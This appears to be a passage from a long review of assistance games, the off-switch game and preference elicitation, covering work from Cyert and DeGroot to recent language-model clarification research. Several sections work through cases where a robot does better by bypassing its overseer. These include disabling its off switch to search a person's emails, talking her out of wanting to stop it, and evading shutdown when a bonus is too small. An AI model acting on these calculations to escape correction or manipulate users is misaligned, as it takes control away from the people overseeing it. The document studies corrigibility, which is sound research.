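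In Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot's theory of *adaptive utility*, people are uncertain about their own utility function and learn about it from experience. They predict how much they will like something, try it, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. It can then be rational to order an unfamiliar dish that will probably be worse than the usual one, because what the person learns may improve many later meals. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) describes such early exploration as an investment that yields information.

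### Programs that choose their questions

By 2000, AI researchers had combined several of these ideas in a program, which Chajewska and colleagues applied to prenatal tests for conditions such as Down syndrome. Both available tests could cause a miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that risk against the risk of having a child with the condition. The usual practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35, as if they all had the same utility function.

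The program instead started with a probability distribution over utility functions, which Chajewska and colleagues estimated from interviews with pregnant women. At each step it asked the question with the highest expected value and updated the distribution. It stopped when the expected loss from its current recommendation fell below a threshold. The researchers tested the program on 51 women's utility functions, using four fifths of them to estimate the distribution and the rest to simulate patients. The model had 108 possible outcomes, but the program asked on average only about two to four questions with a loose threshold and six to nine with a strict one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was at most 0.04 with the loose threshold and 0.015 with the strict one. The largest loss with the loose threshold was 0.28, so some of the advice was bad.

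Russell gives recommending medical treatment as his example of a task where the objective is unknown at first. AI researchers had worked on almost exactly this case more than twenty years earlier, although their program considered only the patient's preferences and not those of the families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers Russell mentions.

The program also looked just one question ahead, which can fail badly. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes in a ring. The user likes two neighboring outcomes, each worth about 0.95, and dislikes the other four, each worth about 0.05. The system doesn't know which pair the user likes. It can choose any pair and get one of the two outcomes at random, or choose a safe option worth about 0.75.

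If the system asks about one outcome and the user likes it, two pairs remain possible. Betting on one of them is worth $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.725$, so the safe option is still better. If the user dislikes that outcome, four pairs remain and betting is even worse. No single answer can change the decision, so a program that looks only one question ahead assigns questions no value and takes the safe option. But three reliable answers are always enough to identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95. In Boutilier's example, each question subtracts 0.02 from the result, so the questions are well worth asking.

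Boutilier therefore treated the whole conversation as a POMDP, a sequential decision problem in which part of the state, here the user's utility function, is hidden. At each step the system either asks another question, which carries a penalty, or makes its decision, which ends the process. His results were preliminary, and crude approximations often left the program stuck in loops or asking nonsensical questions.

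These methods need a probability distribution over what people want, and sometimes nobody has a good one. A cautious alternative is *maximin*, or planning for the worst case, as the robot that avoided lava did. In the treatment example, it selects B, because B is worth at least 3 and A might be worth only 2. That seems overcautious, since it gives up 7 for half of the patients to avoid a result 1 worse. *Minimax regret* instead selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best treatment for a patient is smallest. A falls short by at most 6 and B by at most 7, so it selects A.

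Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, used the rule to decide which questions to ask before a single decision. Regan and Boutilier extended it to sequences of actions, where the machine looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\min_\pi \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[ V_r(\pi^*_r) - V_r(\pi) \big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, $V_r(\pi)$ is the value of the policy under reward $r$, and $\pi^*_r$ is the best policy for $r$. Their program asks whether a particular reward is at least a given number, and concentrates on the rewards that most affect its current plan. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, while 68 percent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a simulated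 task of dividing computing resources between two servers, it asked about only 12 percent of the 900 rewards.

This means that a machine can sometimes choose well without a complete objective. But Regan and Boutilier gave the program a list of every reward that could matter, with upper and lower limits for each, so it could not have detected that a reward was missing.

### What was new after 2016

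Russell's complaint seems fair as a description of mainstream AI. Boutilier wrote in 2002 that researchers had done little work on how to balance the effort of asking questions against the quality of the decision, and named Chajewska and colleagues as the main exception. Regan and Boutilier found that most work on planning with uncertain models had focused on uncertainty about the effects of actions. But three ideas were already established when the first assistance games appeared in 2016: putting probabilities on a person's utility function, calculating the value of a question, and giving up some immediate benefit to keep options open.

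One difference is that a machine in an assistance game acts while it learns, whereas the programs of Chajewska and Boutilier ask their questions first and finish when they make a decision. Suppose that the numbers in the treatment table are monthly, that treatment lasts ten months, and that the patient can't answer questions but the doctor can tell after a month on A which treatment suits her. Sticking with A is worth an average of 60 a month. Starting with A and switching if necessary is worth 87, nearly as much as the 90 from asking at the start. Acting while learning was not entirely new in 2016 either. Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied assistants that help while they infer a person's goal, and Cyert and DeGroot's diners also learn by acting.

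The person's role changed more. The patients in Chajewska's program only answer its questions, and Fern and colleagues modeled the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the person may change her behavior to teach the robot. Researchers had already studied optimal teaching, but in that work the learner's progress was itself the goal.

Boutilier had also imagined strategic users, but with the opposite motive. He suggested that shoppers might want to hide their preferences from a system that uses what it knows about them to increase its own profit. Assistance games exclude this case by giving the machine the person's objective, so Boutilier's suggestion may describe some commercial assistants better than assistance games do.

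The application to shutdown seems to be the most original part, although the mathematics behind it dates from the 1960s. The earlier programs gave advice, so their designers could assume that a person would make the final decision. A program that recommends a prenatal test, for example, cannot carry it out against the woman's wishes. The machine in the off-switch game, however, could bypass the human and act on its own decision.

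## Whether uncertainty makes a machine accept correction

The robot in the off-switch game can bypass the person but has no reason to, as long as she decides well and the robot has sound beliefs about her. Critics have questioned both conditions. Some also doubt that people have the kind of preferences the game assumes.

### When the person makes mistakes

Consider again the robot that finds papers on the floor. Throwing them out is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Suppose the person now makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not the papers matter. Proposing and waiting is then worth

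$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.3 \times 15\,\varepsilon = 7 - 11.5\,\varepsilon$$

Acting at once is still worth 2.5, so the robot should wait only if $\varepsilon$ is below $4.5/11.5$, or about 39 percent. This limit is generous, since someone deciding by coin toss would be wrong half the time.

Now suppose the robot has learned more and is 99 percent sure that the papers are rubbish. Waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.05\,\varepsilon$ and acting at once is worth 9.75. The error rate below which waiting is better falls to $0.15/10.05$, or about 1.5 percent, so the robot does better by bypassing a person who makes one mistake in fifty.

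Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the comparison to any beliefs the robot might have. Let $G$ be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and $L$ the probability that it is bad times its average harm. If acting at once is better than switching off, and both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the robot should wait when

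$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{G+L}$$

As the robot grows more confident in the action, $L$ shrinks and so does the limit.

The two kinds of mistake can also have different rates, and the robot can then have more reason to bypass a careful supervisor than a careless one. If a supervisor approves every proposal, waiting for her is as good as acting at once, so the robot has no reason to bypass her. But suppose the robot is 99 percent sure its proposal is good, and the supervisor never approves a bad proposal but wrongly refuses 2 percent of good ones. Waiting for her is then worth 9.70 and acting at once is worth 9.75, so the robot has a reason to bypass her.

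Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized the problem in their original paper. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also analyzed a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

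$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is its slope, which measures how strongly her decision depends on the action's value. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the first term vanishes, leaving only the loss.

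### Deference that runs out

A robot in an assistance game is supposed to learn what people want, so it should often go from 70 percent sure to 99 percent sure. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* bases an objection on this. An uncertain machine may let people shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it could do better by observing them until it has learned what they know. After that it has no reason to defer and can pursue the goal directly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the article was an attempt by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to convince Russell's research center that its approach won't work.

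Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information may do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose the person with the papers is wrong 10 percent of the time, so that waiting for her is worth 5.85. The robot could instead disable the switch and search her emails to find out whether she needs the papers. If the search is wrong only 5 percent of the time, this option is worth 6.43, so the robot disables the switch.

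Defenders of assistance games can reply that a robot with well-founded beliefs would then be right. If it is 99 percent sure in each of a hundred cases and correct in 99 of them, a person who errs 5 percent of the time makes the results worse by interfering. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove a general version of this for a robot that learns from a person's orders. The best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. They point out that a car going too fast in the snow should let its owner take over, but a car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

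*Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book by a researcher who had worked at his center, grants that this may be fine if a machine can learn people's true preferences from their behavior. That seems right, but the assumption rules out the cases for which people mainly want an off switch, those where the machine is confident and wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the machine's willingness to disobey is a feature, citing Milli and colleagues, or a bug, citing Ryan Carey.

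### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows the damage one typing error could do. A robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates the risky plan's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

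The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as it should be, but not about the sign. Suppose $\theta = 1$ and the person orders the robot to stop. If the robot correctly infers from this that $\theta = 1$, it values the risky plan at 54 instead of 2, so her correction makes the plan look better. Disaster occurs in 5 percent of cases and lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person can expect to lose overall whatever orders she gives.

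Carey then considers a robot that engineers have programmed to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The person can order the safe plan and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. This works only if the faulty robot can't find a route on which nobody can stop it. Engineers could give it a large reward for shutting down, but then even a working robot shuts down and accomplishes nothing. They could instead give it a reward exactly equal to what it loses by shutting down. That works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit. So Carey's examples are also a problem for some alternatives to uncertainty. Carey still thinks shutdown should depend on something simple enough to verify, such as one small module, rather than on a whole set of error-free beliefs about human values.

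Milli and colleagues tested robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about, and robots whose models included irrelevant ones. The robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Those with extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

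Suppose a robot assigns a probability of one in a million to anyone needing papers from the floor, and assumes that people's decisions are right 90 percent of the time. Each time someone stops it, the odds that the papers matter go up by a factor of 9, so after seven independent refusals the robot calculates that the papers probably matter. If the starting probability is zero, no number of refusals will raise it. Astral Codex Ten describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is uncertain only about which color that is. People could correct its choice of color but not its choice of paperclips.

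Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks how many fit its model. If too many don't, it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Carey cites the proposal when warning that a system protected against some errors will still resist correction of the others.

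### What behavior can't reveal

A machine also needs a model of how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't get one from behavior alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns her wants into actions. The machine observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

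A machine could predict every move a chess champion makes without knowing what she wants. She might want to win and play well, want to lose and always do the opposite of what would achieve her goals, or not care about the result and simply move this way. All three explanations predict the same moves in every game, so the machine can't tell them apart by watching more games. If it adopted the second, it would treat her reaching for its off switch as a sign that it was doing something good.

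Scientists usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. Reversing both a person's goal and her planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. An explanation in which she wants to do exactly what she does is even simpler than a realistic one, which has to list human biases. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because simplicity depends on the language used for the description.

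Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that designers could build in. But observation can't confirm those assumptions, so designers can misspecify the machine's prior or its model of human error, just as they can misspecify an objective, and the machine may then be confident but wrong about what people want.

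Making a machine uncertain about its objective improves on giving it a fixed one only if the uncertain version is easier to specify roughly right. A broad list of things people might want seems easier to write than a complete objective, and designers can make it safer by adding to it. The machine also needs a model of human error, and mistakes in that model are harder to make safe. If the machine overestimates how well people decide, it will defer more, but it will also treat their mistakes as what they want. If it underestimates them, it will ignore good corrections. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* raises the concern that designers must get a series of components right enough, including one as basic as identifying which part of the machine's model of the world represents the person.

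### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. Russell is one of the authors. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows which version its code was written for, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

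| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of $(0 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1$. The assistant does better by running the older code without asking, which loses at most 1, and asking only about the newer code, which could crash her computer. The average payoff is then $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. So the best assistant bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her objective exactly.

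The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. She can then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2, and the assistant can always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But in some games, the assistant defers less when the person is given more information, when the assistant is given less, or when the two can exchange only short messages. The assistants act on shared interests throughout, so this isn't evidence of bad motives. It does suggest that a machine with far more information than it could explain to people would often have good reasons to act without asking.

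### When people can't compare their options

In most versions of the game, researchers specify how uncertain the robot is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, instead have it learn a person's preferences from her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. She makes mistakes when two options are nearly equally good. They prove that with such a person, a robot that is certain of her preferences never does best by deferring, so uncertainty is necessary for deference, though not always sufficient.

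Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned a person's preferences from 30 of her noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of those preferences never deferred to her. This matters in practice because an ordinary neural network trained on people's choices produces such an estimate. However, the researchers count any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which seems too strong when the robot does nothing.

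*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a later paper by the same researchers, considers people who can't rank their options. Suppose someone is choosing between a convenient apartment, which scores 8 for convenience and 2 for quiet, and a quiet one, which scores 3 and 9. If she gives convenience half the weight, the quiet apartment wins 6 to 5. If she gives it 65 percent, the convenient one wins 5.9 to 5.1. She has no fixed weight, so if she is forced to choose, she may answer differently on different days.

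A robot that assumes a person has a single ranking of her options will interpret choices that don't fit one as errors, and apparent errors weaken its reason to defer. The paper's remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare two options, and to have the robot keep separate scores for values such as convenience and quiet. If the person is otherwise rational, an alternative to deferring may then score higher on some of her values, but not on all of them. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the original game, where deferring was best.

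### Making shutdown a rule

The 2025 paper also discusses two theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The first shows that a robot that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and that a robot with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The second shows that a robot that can tell good results from bad ones well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

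Designers could add a bonus for obeying shutdown instructions, but a finite bonus can be too small. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, the robot does better by evading shutdown when it has at least eleven tasks left. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless, because it can't tell infinity plus 3 from infinity plus 7. The paper therefore proposes a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares plans by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers how well they do the task only to break ties.

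This solves the problem within the model, but the robot no longer defers for the original reason. It obeys because designers ranked a rule first, and it would obey even if it knew exactly what people wanted. The model also assumes that people have already decided whether to give the instruction, so the rule doesn't cover a robot that keeps them from giving it. And absolute priorities work badly under uncertainty. As the paper notes, a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, like the self-driving car that stays in the garage. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* discusses another approach, in which Thornley and Sami Petersen give the machine itself incomplete preferences.

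### Whether there is anything stable to learn

Some objections apply even to a machine with a perfect model of human error. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, assistance games are wrong to represent what a person wants as a single number for each outcome. A machine that kept several scores would still have to weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time it had to act.

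Spizzirri rejects asking every time because it doesn't scale, but a machine that always asked would keep deferring. If there is no fact about which apartment someone prefers until she decides, a machine can't learn her preference by watching her, however long it watches. That gives it a reason to defer only if its designers give weight to her decision itself. Otherwise, a machine that couldn't rank the apartments might as well pick one at random.

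The off-switch result also doesn't require the person to have a complete and stable utility function. It requires only that one action be better or worse for her than doing nothing, and that her decision depend on which it is. That is often true even of someone with badly conflicting values. For example, she can know that she needs her papers without having decided how much she values liberty.

The problem is harder when the machine can change the person's preferences. Suppose the robot could talk the person out of needing her papers, with 1 deducted for the time and effort. Persuasion is worth 9, compared with 7 for asking, if the robot judges the result by the preferences she ends up with, but only 1.5 if it judges by the preferences she started with. A robot that judged by her final preferences would leave its off switch alone and make sure that she never wanted to use it.

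Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers a related problem in agents that learn their own values. Such an agent may have a motive to influence what it learns, because that determines its later values. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates someone when it pushes her into situations where she acts badly by her own standards. That definition would cover a machine that exploits her impulsiveness, but not one that changes her standards. Spizzirri describes an assistant whose users come to trust it so much that they consent to things they would never otherwise have approved. Asking these users for permission wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would give it.

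### What would settle the question

Much of the dispute is about whether a machine that is uncertain about what people want will still accept correction when its designers have made ordinary mistakes. Researchers could test this by having different teams write the priors and the models of human error, and then adding faults such as reversed signs and missing features. They could let each robot learn for a long time and record how often people managed to stop it when they should have. When a robot overruled someone, the researchers could check who was right. If robots that were 99 percent sure were right about 99 percent of the time, the reply to the problem of fully updated deference would look much stronger. If confident robots were often wrong and people couldn't stop them, designers would need a separate shutdown mechanism in addition to uncertainty.

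*Human Control* (2023) reviews several proposed methods and concludes that none gives a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples, so a method that did would be progress. But experiments can't determine whether a machine should serve the preferences someone had before talking to it or those she has afterwards. Its designers would have to choose, and a machine that followed the wrong rule could still pass every test of whether people can switch it off.

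## Whether assistance games can be made to work in practice

Arguments about deference matter only if someone can build a machine that plays an assistance game well. If nobody can compute what the machine should do, assistance games are not a workable alternative to the standard model.

Assistance games are hard to solve for two reasons. First, the robot has to plan around its own changing beliefs as well as the state of the world. For example, a robot cook considering three recipes has a probability that the person wants each one, and its best action may change as these probabilities do. Second, the robot can't treat the person as a fixed part of its surroundings, because her actions depend on how she expects the robot to interpret them. The right interpretation depends in turn on what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

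### Cooking with a robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with this mutual dependence in 2016 by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players without knowing what the person wants. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule for every case, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup." This turns the game into a POMDP, the kind of problem with a hidden state that Boutilier used for conversations. But at each step the coordinator has

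$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|\mathcal{A}^R|$$

options, where the bars mean "the number of." If each player can prepare one of two ingredients or do nothing, there are 27 options with two recipes and 2,187 with six.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing these rules. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, so when it evaluates a plan for the robot, it already knows how the robot would respond to anything the person did. It can therefore calculate her best action for each recipe and ignore the others. Suppose plan $\sigma$ has the robot take action $a^R$ now and follow plan $v(a^H)$ after the person does $a^H$. The plan's value in state $s$, which includes the recipe she wants, is

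$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The coordinator now has only the robot's actions to choose from, and Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. With two ingredients, the computation took this many seconds:

| Recipes | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 |
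| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times as fast. It also works even if the person makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on how good each action is for her.

In the solutions to the cooking game, the person teaches the robot what she wants through her actions. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, because preparing bread might confuse the robot. With three ingredients, a simulated person and robot following these solutions always made the right meal, while a robot that interpreted her actions as if she were cooking alone failed up to half the time. But success depends on her teaching. In another test, simulated pairs succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the person taught, about 70 percent when she cooked well without teaching, and about 40 percent when she also made mistakes.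 Malik and colleagues found some signs that real people teach robots, but only in what they call a very preliminary pilot study.

### Building a house without the blueprint

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* raised the number to about $10^{400}$. Its assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the blueprint. They work in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each correct change to a block earns them both 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

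The researchers simplified the problem by training the assistant to work with a fixed model of the person. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which could easily build a house when it could see the blueprint. Without the blueprint, most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing and contributed nothing to the house.

Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, along with other adjustments, raised its contribution to 7 percent of the house. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place more blocks. Designers can evidently misspecify the objective in this framework too.

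The researchers' own algorithm separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network estimates how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house and predicts what the person will do next. A search uses these predictions to simulate many continuations of the game, and the network learns to choose the actions that the search selects. This assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. PPO had played the same game without producing a useful assistant, so setting up an assistance game is not enough on its own.

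The model of the person mattered as well. Models that simply maximized reward built much faster than real people. A model that imitated 18 recorded sessions by five people was too slow, finishing 41 percent of a house in ten minutes, when people finished 80 percent. The researchers settled on a mixture of imitation and planning, which finished 75 percent. With this simulated person, they compared their assistant with two that learned by imitation:

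| Assistant | House finished | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates people building | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Plays the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison probably makes the assistance game look better than it should, because the recordings contained only nine sessions with an expert assistant to imitate. The researchers also didn't compare their method with full training on human feedback, partly because people would struggle to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

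Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the expert's imitator, with the new assistant, and with a human expert. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the new assistant's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. The new assistant also significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant broke other incorrect ones. This is the kind of learning from correction that Russell wants, although the game had no off switch for the assistant to bypass.

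### Enough signals for every goal

The Minecraft assistant needed extensive training for a single kind of task. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games that a robot can solve on the spot.

In their example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot thinks A has a probability of 0.2, but the person wants A and puts her block at the side. A *literal* robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wants A would always put the block at the side, and someone who wants B would do so half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises only to

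$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes B. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, again completing B. Whenever the robot initially assigns A a probability below one third, she can't get the shape she wants.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by adding a round of reasoning. Someone who wants B and understands the literal robot would put her block on top, since this leaves no doubt. A *pragmatic* robot expects people to think this way, so if she puts the block at the side, it concludes that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round is enough for an optimal solution if it gives every goal its own signal and signaling doesn't make the outcome worse. Computing time is proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions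 each player has.

The pragmatic robot's certainty depends on an assumption about people, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test the method with human participants. Suppose 20 percent of people want A, and those who want B place their block at random. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone who wants A but only half of those who want B, so it is right 60 percent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot still gives people more control, and in this example it lets people who want A get it.

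Their condition also limits the number of goals. A Minecraft player has a little over 20,000 possible actions, too few for one move to identify which of $10^{400}$ houses is the goal.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* considers games in which a person may have fewer signals than possible wants. The game lasts $T$ rounds, and she may want something different in each. Suppose she has two signals for six possible wants. One response by the assistant satisfies wants 1 to 3, another satisfies 4 to 6, and a third satisfies 2 to 5. The best pair is the first two, which together satisfy all six wants. Starting with the third, because it satisfies the most wants on its own, leads to a worse pair, since adding either of the others satisfies only one more.

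Finding the best set of responses becomes very hard as the numbers grow. The paper proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best fixed strategies would have earned. This limit holds unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomized algorithm, which is an open question.

The paper also gives algorithms that approach 63 percent. Over $T$ rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$, or $T^{-1/2}$ if the players agree on a code beforehand, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making this bound ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without a code and 100 times as many with one.

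These guarantees require the person, as well as the assistant, to follow a particular algorithm, which few users would do. The assistant also observes the reward after every round, unlike the robot in the original game. A designer would have to supply this reward, perhaps from user ratings, and that would introduce another proxy.

The guarantees also assume that what happens in the game doesn't affect what the person wants next. If an adversary can choose each want after watching the previous rounds, the paper proves that the players may never do as well as the best fixed pair of strategies. With two signals and three wants, some fixed pair would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds. But the adversary can always pick a want that the players will convey at most half the time, so they fall short of that pair by at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they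 play. Real people don't choose their wants to defeat an assistant, but the guarantees still don't cover an assistant that changes what people want.

### Language model assistants

*AssistanceZero* ends with a plan for training language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user and another would judge the result against the description. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less to gain from fooling the user.

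Researchers have already built much of this. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes extracting users' goals from real chat logs and giving them to a simulated user and a judge, but not to the assistant. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), only the simulated user knows what an ambiguous question means, and the assistant learns when to ask. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that every assistant trained with simulated users improved on the original model.

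Simulated users are popular because, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains, this kind of learning can take many trial conversations. But an assistant may learn to serve the simulated users' habits instead of real people's.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define a conversation as an assistance game. They write that existing algorithms for such games can't handle natural language, so their program, REVOIR, uses an approximation that requires no training. A language model suggests several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the effort.

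In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences after being given examples of what other users liked. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR relied more on corrections when users could give them, while ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

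REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could fail in cases like Boutilier's ring, where one answer was worthless by itself but three together were valuable. It also relies on a language model's estimate of how well an action would satisfy the user. Human annotators agreed with the simulated users about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have yet to evaluate the program with real users.

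Another method achieves some of the same benefits without guessing people's goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. They cut off human-written training examples where a language model gave the continuation too low a probability. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions. So an assistant can leave some decisions to people without reasoning about what they want. But this method offers little protection when a programmer wants something unusual and the predictable code is wrong.

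### What would persuade a skeptic

The Minecraft network has roughly six million parameters, judging by the size of its layers. Llama-3.1-70B, which REVOIR used in the kitchen, has more than ten thousand times as many. REVOIR also ran on commercial models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only as an addition to models already trained in other ways.

The difference in goals may matter more than the difference in size. A program can check a Minecraft house block by block, and the designers know that the person wants a house. A commercial assistant has to help with tasks that nobody listed in advance, and the results are often hard to check.

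The Minecraft results should persuade skeptics that assistance games with enormous numbers of possible goals are not hopeless to compute. They give much less reason to think that the approach would improve commercial assistants. A better test of that would give two teams the same large language model, computing power and human data. One team would train the model to play an assistance game, and the other would train it with the best conventional methods. Real people would use both assistants for weeks on their own work, including tasks that neither team had anticipated. Both assistants would be able to act without permission, so the researchers could measure how often each wrongly bypassed its user.

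Skeptics would have good reason to change their minds if an assistant built on assistance games served people better than a conventionally trained one, accepted more justified corrections, and kept these advantages as models grew. If conventional training did equally well, assistance games might still be a useful way to describe good assistants, but there would be little practical reason to build assistants that way.

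## Prediction systems trained on the wrong label

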